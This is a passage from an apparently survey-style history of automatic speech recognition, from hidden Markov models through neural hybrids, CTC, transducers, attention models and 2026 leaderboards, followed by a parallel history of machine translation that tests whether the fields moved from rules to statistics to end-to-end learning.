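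People also chose the structure of the model. A hidden Markov model assumes that each slice of sound depends only on the current state and not on the slices around it, which isn't true of speech. Baker treated this assumption as an instruction to the designer to give any part of the past that matters its own state. In his own system, he did this with a hand-made dictionary and hand-written grammars with no probabilities attached. The founding work of the statistical stage therefore contained as much hand-written grammar as Harpy did, and the first knowledge that data replaced was knowledge about sounds.

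### A slow and disputed change

Makhoul and Schwartz write that only a handful of organisations used hidden Markov models until the mid-1980s. Researchers from the Institute for Defense Analyses explained the method at a workshop in 1980, which prompted AT&T and BBN, the builder of HWIM, to adopt it. In 1984 DARPA started a new programme on continuous speech, and within about two years BBN researchers had shown that hidden Markov models did better than the alternatives.

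There were serious reasons to doubt the statistical approach. Huang, Baker and Reddy recall that linguists knew no natural language fits a model with a fixed number of states, and that AI researchers doubted anything so simple could replace the higher levels of knowledge Newell's group had called for. Supporters replied that a Markov model of language did not have to be true, only close enough to rank the right sentence first. Early results did not settle the matter. Ney (2013) lists two early prototypes, an IBM system that recognized 5,000 words spoken one at a time and a European system that recognized 1,000 words in continuous speech. Both worked only for speakers they had been trained on.

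Schlüter dates the main period of criticism to 1985–93. Critics said that statistical models had too many parameters, that their performance would level off, and that they "will never work for large vocabularies". They proposed a return to rules, with linguistic grammars for the language model and expert systems for the sounds. Schlüter says these rule-based systems had limited success because they took enormous manual effort, their rules left gaps and contradicted one another, and they broke down easily. Ney (2017) gives the same account in nearly the same words. Both men worked on statistical methods, which prevailed, so this account of the critics' case comes from their opponents. One review from the time supports it. In 1988 an anonymous reviewer wrote that "The crude force of computers is not science" when rejecting a paper on translation by Jelinek's group.

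The critics were wrong about vocabulary. Baker co-founded Dragon Systems in 1982. According to the Saras Institute, the company released the first general-purpose commercial dictation system in 1997. By then, research systems had vocabularies of more than 65,000 words.

### Sphinx and the shared benchmarks

The new American programme also changed how researchers compared systems. Everyone trained their systems on the same recordings, tested them on the same unseen sentences and used the same measure, word error rate. Differences in error rate were now much more likely to come from the methods than the earlier differences between HWIM and Harpy, which worked on different tasks.

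The first widely used collection of this kind, Resource Management, consisted of queries to a naval database, read aloud and drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Kai-Fu Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon used it to train and test Sphinx, a system they developed in 1987. Sphinx could recognize continuous speech from speakers who were not in its training data. According to documentation from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes such recordings, Lee trained it on about 4,200 sentences from 105 speakers and tested it on 150 sentences from 15 speakers.

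*An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, Hon and Reddy, 1990) reports that Sphinx got 96% of words right with a grammar of perplexity 20, 94% with one of perplexity 60 and 71% with no grammar. The 71% figure is slightly generous because, without a grammar, Lee counted confusions between words that sound alike as correct. Sphinx had learned its sound models from data, but it still depended on a restrictive grammar, much as Hearsay-II had.

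The best published error rate on Resource Management with the perplexity-60 grammar then fell from about 20% to 3.6% over roughly four years. Huang, Alleva and colleagues (1990) improved the sound features and models in Sphinx and reached 4.3% with that grammar and 19.9% without a grammar.

As each task became manageable, the organisers added a harder one. A chart from the US standards institute NIST, reproduced in *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, runs from Resource Management in the late 1980s through newspaper articles read aloud to broadcasts and telephone conversations. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports a lowest error of 13.5% on broadcast news, down from 16.2% a year earlier.

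Not everyone accepted the measure. At a colloquium in 1993, Makhoul and Schwartz described the arrival of accurate recognition on ordinary workstations as a "paradigm shift". Stephen Levinson objected in *Speech Recognition Technology* that this misused Kuhn's term. He compared hidden Markov models to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, which astronomers could keep making more accurate by adding circles, without learning what moved the planets. He argued that a real shift would make meaning the central problem and derive the transcript from it.

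Levinson was in the minority, but his objection complicates the history. The 1971–76 programme scored systems on meaning, while the benchmarks of the 1980s scored them on words. The standard of success therefore changed along with the method, as Kuhn would lead one to expect.

### Machines and people in 1997

Steady progress on a benchmark doesn't show how far there is to go. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) compared the best published machine results on six sets of recordings with those of human listeners.

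| Task | Machine error | Human error |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits | 0.72% | 0.009% |
| Single letters | 5% | 1.6% |
| Naval database queries | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Business news read aloud, close microphone | 6.6% | about 0.4% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 43% | 4% |
| Spotting 20 keywords in telephone conversations | 31.1% missed | 7.4% missed |

In the digit figures, a string is wrong if any digit in it is wrong. In the keyword test, people judged only segments that a machine had picked out, so their miss rate could not have been below 7.2%.

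On most tasks machines made at least ten times as many errors as people, but the exact ratios are unreliable. The human error rate of 0.1% comes from one listener who missed 3 words out of 2,561, and the listeners for business news voted in groups of three. On letters, people took a harder test than the machines did. Lippmann also used the best machine for each task, and no single system could have matched all those scores. The 4% human error rate for conversation is uncertain too, since *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) later measured professional transcribers at 5.9% on another set of Switchboard calls. These problems are too small to close the gap on conversation, where the machine error rate was 43%.

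Lippmann's more detailed comparisons show that machines were much worse than people at recognizing the sounds themselves. Without a grammar, the best machine got 17% of words wrong on the naval queries, while people got 2% wrong in nonsense sentences drawn from a vocabulary of similar size. People were also better at predicting words. In an informal guessing game, their perplexity was lower than that of trigram models by a factor of three or more.

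Noise and speaking style greatly affected machine error rates. In car noise, people made about 1% errors, while a machine made 12.8% even after it had adapted to the noise. In another experiment, people held spontaneous conversations and later read the transcripts aloud. The machine error rate was 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the same words read aloud.

### Slower gains on conversation

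Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers, became the standard test of conversational speech recognition. Lippmann reports that more training data and better modelling cut the error rate from about 67%, in a result published in 1994, to roughly 40% by 1996. By the early 2010s, just before neural networks greatly improved the results, the best rate was around 14%. If the error rate had kept falling by the same proportion each year as in 1994–96, it would have gone from 40% to 14% in about four years instead of around fifteen.

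These figures establish a slower average pace, but not a plateau. They come from different test calls, and two endpoints cannot show whether errors fell gradually or stopped falling for several years. The official tests also kept changing. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* series, which began in 2002, covered broadcast news, telephone calls and meetings, so researchers divided their efforts among several hard problems.

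The critics of 1985–93 had predicted that statistical models would level off. They were closer to the truth about conversational speech than about vocabulary, but that did not make their remedy right. Researchers spent the 2000s refining the same framework with more data, better adaptation to speakers and new training methods, and Huang, Baker and Reddy observe that its basic algorithms for learning and search had hardly changed in 40 years. The Gaussian mixture was the first part to be replaced, and the neural networks that took its place inside the hidden Markov model learned more from data than it had.

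## Neural and end-to-end speech recognition

By 1989 researchers were putting neural networks inside hidden Markov models. These hybrid systems did not overtake systems that used Gaussian mixtures until about 2011, when researchers had deeper networks, more recordings and much faster processors for training.

### Networks inside hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model needs a score for how well each slice of sound fits each of its states. Gaussian mixtures supplied those scores in most systems, but a neural network can supply them too. In *A Continuous Speech Recognition System Embedding MLP into HMM*, Bourlard and Morgan trained a network to estimate the probability of each of 50 German speech sounds from nine neighbouring slices of sound at a time. The hidden Markov model then used the Viterbi algorithm to find the best path through those estimates.

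The estimates needed a correction first. A network estimates the probability of a speech sound given the audio, but a hidden Markov model needs the probability of the audio given the speech sound. By Bayes' theorem, dividing by how common the speech sound is gives a score that can stand in for the second probability:

score = P(speech sound | audio) / P(speech sound)

Suppose the network gives "t" a probability of 40% and "sh" 20%, but "t" makes up 8% of the training data and "sh" only 1%. Dividing each probability by the sound's share of the training data gives scores of 5 for "t" and 20 for "sh", so "sh" fits the audio better. The network gave "t" the higher probability largely because "t" is common. In one of Bourlard and Morgan's tests, this correction raised the word recognition rate, which is 100% minus the word error rate, from 27% to 50%.

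The overall gains were small. For three speakers, the hybrid scored 59.7%, 51.9% and 54.3%, while the same hidden Markov model without a network scored 54.4%, 47.4% and 54.2%. The best network in early tests had no hidden layer (its inputs connected directly to its outputs), so Bourlard and Morgan continued with that design.

Renals, Morgan and colleagues (1994), in *Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition*, tested a network with about 300,000 weights on Resource Management, a set of spoken naval queries. When the network replaced the Gaussian mixtures in a simple hidden Markov model, the word error rate fell from 11.0% to 5.8%. A full statistical system, with more than 3,000 models of sounds in context instead of the simple model's 69, had an error rate of 3.8%, which fell to 3.2% when its estimates were combined with the network's. A network could improve the best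 statistical system but could not yet replace its Gaussian mixtures. Training such a network took a day or two on a special machine with 16 processors.

Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) write in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that earlier hardware and training methods could not handle many hidden layers and large amounts of data. Networks with one hidden layer did not improve on Gaussian mixtures enough to displace them, and Gaussian mixtures were also easier to train on many computers at once. For years, the main practical use of networks was to supply extra sound features to Gaussian systems.

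### The deep hybrids of 2011 and 2012

At Microsoft, Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, trained deep networks on about 300 hours of telephone conversations. On one set of test calls, the word error rate fell from 27.4% with Gaussian mixtures to 18.5%. Hinton and colleagues break this improvement into steps and add results for a second set of calls, from Switchboard:

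| Acoustic model | Hours of training data | Switchboard calls | Fisher calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 309 | 26.0% | 29.4% |
| The same, with neighbouring slices as input | 309 | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 309 | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| The same, after further refinement | 309 | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, adapted to each speaker | 2,000 | 17.1% | 18.6% |

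The one-layer network was worse than Gaussian mixtures until it could use neighbouring slices of audio. Arranging about the same number of weights in seven layers then cut errors by almost a quarter. The refined deep network did slightly better than a Gaussian system trained on more than six times as much data. These results compare acoustic models, not complete recognisers. The best complete Gaussian systems of the period used extra processing and reached an error rate of about 14% on Switchboard.

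The early deep networks also used a new training method. Researchers first trained each layer in turn to model the sound without labels, then trained the whole network to predict the states of the hidden Markov model. The first step, called "pre-training", reduced the error rate on Switchboard by less than one percentage point, though it attracted much attention. Graphics processors may have mattered more, since they made training 10 to 100 times faster.

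The improvement also varied by task. Deep networks removed about a third of the errors on telephone calls, but on broadcast news the error rate fell only from 18.8% to 17.5%. On YouTube videos it fell from 52.3% to 47.6%. By 2015 a hybrid had reached an error rate of 8.0% on the Switchboard calls in the table.

Hybrids were easy for laboratories to adopt. Huang, Baker and Reddy point out that engineers could keep decades of existing speech technology and replace only the Gaussian mixtures. Schlüter's dates show that neural networks entered the pipeline one part at a time. Networks transformed sound features by 2000 and served as language models by 2007. In 2013 researchers began training them to extract features directly from the sound wave.

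But hybrids were awkward to train. *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN* (2014) explains that engineers had to build a complete Gaussian system to label every slice of the training recordings with a state before they could train the network on those labels. Hybrids also still needed a pronunciation dictionary and a separate language model.

### Connectionist temporal classification

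A second of speech contains about 100 slices of sound but perhaps only 15 letters, and transcripts do not show which slices belong to which letter. Earlier systems solved this alignment problem with hidden Markov models. End-to-end recognisers need another solution, and researchers developed three main ones.

The oldest of these methods is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2006. For every slice of sound, the network assigns a probability to each letter and to a "blank" symbol that stands for no letter. Choosing one symbol per slice produces a path. To turn a path into text, the program merges consecutive repeats of a symbol and then deletes the blanks.

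Suppose a recording has three slices, and in each one the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and blank 0.4. There are eight possible paths, shown here with a dash for blank:

| Path | Probability of each path | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| a a a | 0.216 | a |
| a a –, or – a a | 0.144 | a |
| a – –, or – a –, or – – a | 0.096 | a |
| a – a | 0.144 | aa |
| – – – | 0.064 | nothing |

Six paths give "a", and their probabilities add up to 0.792. The path "a, blank, a" gives "aa", because the blank keeps the two letters from merging. A CTC network must also put a blank between the two "l"s in "hello". If the correct transcript is "a", training adjusts the weights to raise the total of 0.792. It doesn't matter which of the six paths has the highest probability, so nobody has to mark where the letter begins and ends.

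A long recording has too many paths to list, but a version of the forward algorithm can add up their probabilities, as it does for hidden Markov models. *End-to-End Neural Segmental Models for Speech Recognition* (2017) treats CTC and hidden Markov models as special cases of one mathematical framework. The change from statistical to end-to-end methods was therefore less abrupt than one might expect from the names. CTC kept the sum over hidden paths but dropped the pronunciation dictionary and the fixed set of speech sounds.

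CTC's main weakness is that it predicts each symbol independently of the others. Suppose a word could equally be "sail" or "sale". The network might give "i" and "l" 50% each as the third letter, and "l" and "e" 50% each as the fourth. "Saie" would then be as probable as either real word. A deep network can partly avoid this by processing the whole recording before it assigns probabilities, but CTC systems have usually needed a separate language model to work well. *Integrating Speech Recognition into Intelligent Information Systems* (2025) cites a CTC recogniser from 2014 that got 27.3% of words wrong on newspaper articles read aloud, and 6.7% when its designers combined it with a conventional system.

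### Transducers and attention

Graves proposed the transducer in 2012 as an extension of CTC. It adds a second network that reads the symbols written so far, acting as a built-in language model. A third, smaller network combines the second network's output with the sound. At each step the system either writes another symbol or moves on to the next slice. After writing "sai", it can give "l" a high probability and "e" a low one. Like CTC, it works through the sound in order, so it can produce text while someone is still speaking. For this reason, *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) describes it as ideal for industrial use.

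The third design, the attention encoder-decoder, came to speech from machine translation in 2014 and 2015. An encoder network turns the recording into a sequence of lists of numbers, h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. Before writing each symbol, the system gives every list a weight and takes the weighted average:

context = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + α₃h₃ + …

The weights α add up to 1. While writing the "a" in "cat", the system might give the middle of the recording a weight of 0.8 and the beginning and end 0.1 each. A decoder network then predicts the next symbol from the weighted average and the symbols it has already written. *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Chiu, Sainath and colleagues, 2017) compares the encoder to an acoustic model, the weights to dynamic time warping and the decoder to a language model. A single training process adjusts all three.

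| Design | Introduced | How it aligns sound and text | Does the next symbol depend on earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 2006 | Adds up all paths, in order | No |
| Transducer | 2012 | Adds up all paths, in order | Yes |
| Attention | 2014 | Learns weights over the whole recording | Yes |

*Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2017) notes that attention models, unlike CTC and transducers, do not assume that sound and text run in the same order. This suits translation, where words often change places. In speech recognition the order never changes, so an attention model has to learn from data a constraint that the other two designs have built in.

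### When end-to-end systems began to win

The first attention models were much less accurate than hybrids. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015) reports an error rate of 14.1% on Google voice searches without a dictionary or a language model, compared with 8.0% for Google's best hybrid.

The Chinese company Baidu studied the effect of more data. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, trained the same CTC network on random samples of a collection of about 12,000 hours:

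| Hours of training data | Error, ordinary speech | Error, noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

Amodei and colleagues summarise this as 40% fewer errors for every tenfold increase in data. Errors fell by about that much when the data grew from 1,200 to 12,000 hours, but by more than half when it grew from 120 to 1,200. The experiment did not include a hybrid system trained on the same recordings, so it does not show how much data CTC needed to overtake a hybrid. Deep Speech 2 used a separate language model to choose its final transcript.

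Two years later, an attention model at Google clearly outperformed the company's conventional system. Chiu and colleagues trained the model on about 12,500 hours of voice searches. Its error rate on voice search was 5.6%, compared with 6.7% for the conventional system. On dictation, its error rate was 4.1%, compared with 5.0%.

This win depended on changes to the model and its training as well as on data. Trained on the same 12,500 hours, the basic attention model had an error rate of 9.2%, well behind the conventional system. Chiu and colleagues then made a series of changes, such as having the model write fragments of words instead of single letters and giving it several sets of attention weights. Together, the changes lowered the error rate to 6.7%, matching the conventional system. Training the model directly to make fewer word errors lowered the rate to 5.8%, and adding a separate language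 model lowered it by a final 0.2 points. That language model took up 80 gigabytes, compared with 0.4 for the end-to-end network.

In the same month, *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) described end-to-end systems as generally worse than the best hybrids. Outside the largest companies, that was still true in 2019. Lüscher, Beck and colleagues (2019), in *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech*, compared the two approaches on audiobooks, with separate tests for clean and more difficult recordings:

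| Training data | Hybrid: clean / difficult | Attention: clean / difficult |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 5.8% / 18.6% | 14.7% / 40.8% |
| 960 hours | 4.4% / 10.0% | 4.8% / 15.4% |
| 960 hours, best versions | 2.3% / 5.0% | 2.8% / 9.3% |

When trained on 100 hours of speech, the attention model made more than twice as many errors as the hybrid. With 960 hours, their error rates were close on clean recordings. Part of the difference in the first two rows comes from the hybrid's separate language model, since the attention model had none. In the last row, both had strong language models, and the hybrid still made fewer errors.

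Lüscher and colleagues also list a Google attention model with error rates of 2.5% and 5.8%, close to those of their best hybrid. Google trained it on the same 960 hours of recordings, but hid random stretches of time and bands of frequency so that the network could not rely on any one clue. This better use of the data removed most of the hybrid's lead.

End-to-end recognition did not overtake hybrids on a single date. *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020) dates the start of the shift to end-to-end models to 2015. By 2021, according to *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, end-to-end models had the best results on most benchmarks, but many commercial products still used hybrids. *A Comparative Analysis on ASR System Combination* (2025) still studied hybrids alongside all three end-to-end designs.

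### The human parity claims of 2016 and 2017

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its recogniser transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as people did. Its error rate was 5.8% on calls between strangers, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers. On calls between friends and family, its error rate was 11.0% and the transcribers' was 11.3%.

IBM repeated the human measurement in 2017 with more careful transcribers. The best of them had error rates of 5.1% on calls between strangers and 6.8% on calls between friends and family. IBM's own recogniser had 5.5% and 10.3%, so it was close to the human result only on calls between strangers. IBM's researchers also pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the test calls between strangers appeared in the training recordings. Microsoft reported 5.1% on those calls later that year.

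These results compare specific systems with specific transcribers on two small sets of American phone calls. Both companies combined several neural networks and relied on hidden Markov models, so their claims are about hybrid systems. End-to-end systems were not yet competitive on this task.

Amodei and colleagues made a wider comparison in 2015. They paid online workers, mostly in the United States, to transcribe clips of about five seconds, and scored only the better of two transcripts for each clip.

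| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles read aloud (1992 test) | 3.60% | 5.03% |
| Audiobooks, clean | 5.33% | 5.83% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.55% | 4.85% |
| British, Irish, Australian and similar accents | 13.56% | 8.15% |
| European accents, non-native speakers | 17.55% | 12.76% |
| Indian accents | 22.44% | 22.15% |
| Articles read in buses, cafés and streets | 21.79% | 11.84% |

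The machine made fewer errors than the paid workers on clean read speech, nearly matched them on Indian accents and did worse elsewhere. It probably came close on Indian accents because the workers were unfamiliar with them. Even its advantage on newspaper articles depends on which people it is compared with. Lippmann's groups of listeners had an error rate of about 0.4% on similar material in 1997, less than a tenth of the paid workers' rate.

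### Training on far larger collections

Transcribed speech is expensive, and most of the world's languages have little of it. In 2020 researchers at Facebook introduced wav2vec 2.0, which learns mainly from recordings without transcripts. The program hides parts of a recording and trains a network to pick the right content for each gap from a set of alternatives. Engineers then train the network with CTC on a small amount of transcribed speech. With 53,000 hours of untranscribed audio, ten minutes of transcribed speech and a separate language model, wav2vec 2.0 had an error rate of 4.8% on clean audiobooks. Lüscher's attention model had reached the same error rate with 960 hours of transcribed speech, though without a language model.

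For Whisper in 2022, OpenAI instead collected 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet, accepted that many of the transcripts would be imperfect, and trained an attention encoder-decoder on this data. The dataset was more than 50 times the size of Google's in 2017. On clean audiobooks, Whisper was no better than a wav2vec 2.0 model trained specifically on audiobooks. Across a wide range of other recordings, it made less than half as many errors as that model, because its training data covered many more speakers, microphones and subjects.

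In November 2025, Meta (formerly Facebook) released Omnilingual ASR, which extended wav2vec 2.0 to more than 1,600 languages. The company reported character error rates below 10% for 78% of those languages.

### Recognisers built on language models

Many of the best recognisers of 2025 and 2026 use a large language model as their decoder. A speech encoder turns the recording into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network converts these into a form the language model can take as input, as if they were words. The language model then writes the transcript. Canary Qwen, for example, joins a speech encoder from NVIDIA to Alibaba's language model Qwen.

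The Open ASR Leaderboard publicly compares such systems. It runs open models on the same hardware and standardizes all transcripts, for example by removing punctuation and words such as "um" (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, *Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2025). By March 2026 it covered 86 systems. The table gives average error rates on English clips of up to about 30 seconds, and speed as a multiple of real time.

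| System | Decoder | Error | Speed | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | Attention | 5.42% | 525 | 14 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | Language model | 5.52% | 280 | 6 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | Language model | 5.63% | 418 | 1 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | Transducer | 6.05% | 3,390 | 1 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 7.40% | 2,730 | 1 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Attention | 7.44% | 146 | 99 |
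| Meta Omnilingual ASR LLM 7B v2 | Attention | 8.14% | 66 | 1,676 |

Six of the top ten systems used language models as decoders, and two others were commercial products whose designs are secret. Canary Qwen led when the leaderboard covered a little over 60 models, according to The Decoder's *Open ASR leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models*. But the leader in March 2026, Cohere Transcribe, used an ordinary attention decoder. IBM soon took the lead with a new version of Granite Speech at 5.33%, and gmagazine reports that two more systems have since gone lower. Less than a percentage point separates the top systems, so the ranking is weak evidence that one type of decoder is better than another.

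CTC and transducers are still used because they are fast. The best transducer was more than six times as fast as Cohere Transcribe and made only slightly more errors. Covering more languages can make a model less accurate in English. When NVIDIA expanded its Canary 1B model from 4 languages to 25, its English error rate rose from 6.50% to 7.15%. Omnilingual ASR ranks only 53rd in English, but its average error rate on the leaderboard for five other European languages is 4.39%, lower than Whisper's 4.81%.

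Recognisers that use language models as decoders are hard to classify as end-to-end. Engineers pursued end-to-end training partly to avoid building the acoustic and language models separately, but some of the best systems again join two separately trained models. They do so for much the same reason as in Jelinek's day, because a language model can learn from text that has no matching audio. Both parts are now neural networks, however, and engineers can train them further as a single system.

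### Accents, noise and invented text

Codesota's *Speech-to-text* (2026) reports that the best systems have error rates of about 1 to 2% on clean audiobooks, and that they now differ in how well they handle meetings, telephone calls and noisy recordings. Long recordings are also harder than short ones. On talks, interviews and company earnings calls, Srivastav and colleagues report average error rates of 7.3% for the best commercial system and 9.7% for the best open one.

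Average error rates can hide large differences between speakers. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from five large American companies on interviews. They found an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The leaderboard now includes interviews with African American speakers among its long recordings, but its headline average combines them with other material, so it doesn't show whether the gap has closed.

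Neural decoders have also introduced a new type of error. When a Gaussian system got a word wrong, it usually output a similar-sounding one. A decoder that predicts each word partly from the words before it can produce a fluent sentence that nobody spoke, especially during a silence. In tests of Whisper in 2023, Koenecke and colleagues found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of clips. Nearly 40% of these were harmful in some way, for example because they described violence. CTC is less prone to inventing text because it ties every letter to a particular slice of sound.

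The word error rate is a poor measure of the harm done by invented sentences. It counts each one as a few inserted words, which hardly affect an average over many hours of speech, but one invented sentence in a medical record may do more harm than dozens of misspelled names.

### Whether pre-training is a fourth stage

*Integrating Speech Recognition into Intelligent Information Systems* divides the history into four phases: templates, statistical models, deep learning and large models. The fourth phase resembles Dhar's last paradigm, in which engineers start from a general pre-trained model instead of training a new one for each task.

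One can make a good case for a fourth stage from how engineers work. Of the 78 open designs that Srivastav and colleagues classify, 25 use Whisper's encoder or a version of it, and another 15 use encoders trained on untranscribed speech, as in wav2vec 2.0. Many of the languages in Omnilingual ASR never had enough transcribed speech to train a good recogniser from scratch.

The case is weaker on methods. Engineers adapt wav2vec 2.0 with CTC, and Whisper is an attention encoder-decoder, so both use designs that existed by 2015. English rankings also show no clear change in which type of system leads. In March 2026, the best system with a wav2vec-style encoder ranked 53rd, and a system with an ordinary attention decoder ranked above every system with a pre-trained language model.

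If a stage is defined by which paradigm gives the best results, large-scale pre-training is a new stage for languages with little transcribed speech, where older methods perform much worse. For English, it is better described as a development within the end-to-end stage.

### Did speech recognition pass through three stages?

Premise 1 is that speech recognition passed through rule-based, statistical and end-to-end stages, in that order. The dates when each method first appeared and then became dominant partly support this premise.

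| Method | Early example | When it was dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1952 | Isolated words, until about 1980 |
| Hand-written knowledge | Early 1970s | Continuous speech, in the 1970s |
| Hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures or simpler sound models | 1975 | Late 1980s to about 2010 |
| Neural networks inside hidden Markov models | 1989 | About 2011 to the late 2010s |
| End-to-end networks | 2006 | From about 2018–21, depending on the data |

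For continuous speech, the three named methods became dominant in the order the premise gives. But the premise omits template matching, which came first and led in isolated-word recognition, and hybrid systems, which led for most of a decade and produced the human parity results. The case for a rule-based stage is the weakest of the three, because Harpy and Hearsay-II both learned some of their knowledge from recordings.

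The order in which methods first appeared is less clear-cut. Statistical recognisers appeared alongside Hearsay-II and Harpy, and hybrids appeared just as hidden Markov models were becoming dominant. The time from a method's first appearance to its dominance also varied, from a little over ten years for hidden Markov models and end-to-end networks to more than twenty for hybrids. An observer in 1989 could have named the method that would lead in 2012, but would have had little basis for predicting when it would do so.

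A looser version of premise 1 fits the evidence better. Each time a new approach took the lead from the 1970s onwards, systems began learning from data something that people had previously specified. Hidden Markov models learned the probabilities of sounds and words, deep hybrids learned many of their own sound features, and end-to-end networks learned pronunciation. However, many of the best recent systems again combine separately trained parts, so systems have not become steadily simpler.

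## Whether other abilities followed the same order

Premise 2 covers a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that, over time, systems learn more from data and people write less of them by hand. The strong claim is that every domain goes through a rule-based, a statistical and an end-to-end stage, in that order, without skipping any. *Artificial Intelligence* comes close to the strong claim, describing "a pattern from rules to statistics to data-driven methods" in vision, language processing and machine learning.

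Speech recognition fits the weak claim better than the strong one, and the histories of six other domains are just as uneven.

### Machine translation

Translation is the closest match to speech recognition, partly because some of the same people worked on both, but its statistical idea came before the first working rules. In 1949 Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation suggested translating by computer with methods from code-breaking and information theory. Researchers soon abandoned the idea on theoretical grounds. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) argue in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* that the real obstacles were weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text.

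IBM and Georgetown University gave the first public demonstration of machine translation in 1954, using a very small vocabulary and grammar. *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2014) describes the systems of the following decade as large bilingual dictionaries with some rules for word order. In 1966 a US government committee concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, and American research almost stopped for over a decade. The US Air Force still installed a rule-based system called Systran in 1970, and the European Commission adopted it in 1976.

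The statistical turn came from Jelinek's speech group at IBM. To translate a French sentence, the group's program looked for the English sentence that maximised this product:

P(English) × P(French | English)

This is the speech formula with French text in place of sound. A language model supplies the first factor. To calculate the second, the program assumes that each English word produces zero or more French words, which are then placed in the French sentence. The designers chose that structure and used expectation-maximisation to estimate its probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages.

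From 40,000 pairs of sentences, the program learned that "the" usually produces one French word, most often "le" (61%) or "la" (18%). It gave "bravo" a 99% probability as the translation of "hear", because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!". It also learned that two "hears" usually correspond to one "bravo".

Brown and colleagues then translated 73 new sentences with an English vocabulary of 1,000 words. Only 5% of the results matched the official translation exactly, but 48% were reasonable translations. Correcting all the output took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 to type the translations from scratch.

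This wasn't enough to displace rule-based translation. Wilks (1994), in *Stone Soup and the French Room*, judged that IBM's system had done better than many sceptics expected but had not equalled Systran. Hutchins wrote that statistical methods had dominated research since 2000, and credited large text collections, free software and accepted automatic measures of quality. The best known of these measures, BLEU, scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human one. Google still used Systran for most languages until 2007, and many researchers kept some rules, for example to rearrange English sentences before translating them into Japanese.

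Neural translation also had an early start. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) cites two attempts from 1997. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) attributes the long neglect that followed to poor results and limited hardware. Neural networks returned as parts of statistical systems, where they scored phrases or re-ranked candidate translations, much as speech researchers had put them inside hidden Markov models. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) proposed a single network for the whole task and called this a "radical departure". *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) describes the resulting change in mainstream research as sudden.

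Results from WMT, an annual translation competition, show how suddenly neural systems replaced statistical ones. In 2015 the one neural entry lost to statistical systems. In 2016 Sennrich, Haddow and Birch entered the neural systems described in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* in eight translation directions. Human judges rated them best or joint best in seven, among entries that used only the competition's training data. By 2017 most entries were neural, including the one described in *SYSTRAN Purely Neural MT Engines for WMT2017*, from the company that had supplied the Air Force's translation rules.

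Edinburgh's success owed a lot to a new way of using text that had no translation. A single translation network had no separate language model to train on such text, so Sennrich and colleagues machine-translated English news into German and trained their German–English network on the resulting pairs. Its BLEU score rose from 28.5 to 36.2. Neural systems still needed a lot of paired text, and Koehn and Knowles (2017) found in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* that a statistical system was better when trained on less than about 15 million words of it.

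General language models have since overtaken systems built only to translate. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall in the 2025 competition and led in 14 language pairs. Professional annotators placed the human translations in the top group for only six of 15 pairs. For the 2026 competition, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) used existing general models without training a translation model, as described in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. Two general models translated each text and revised the result seven times, and a language model then picked the best version.

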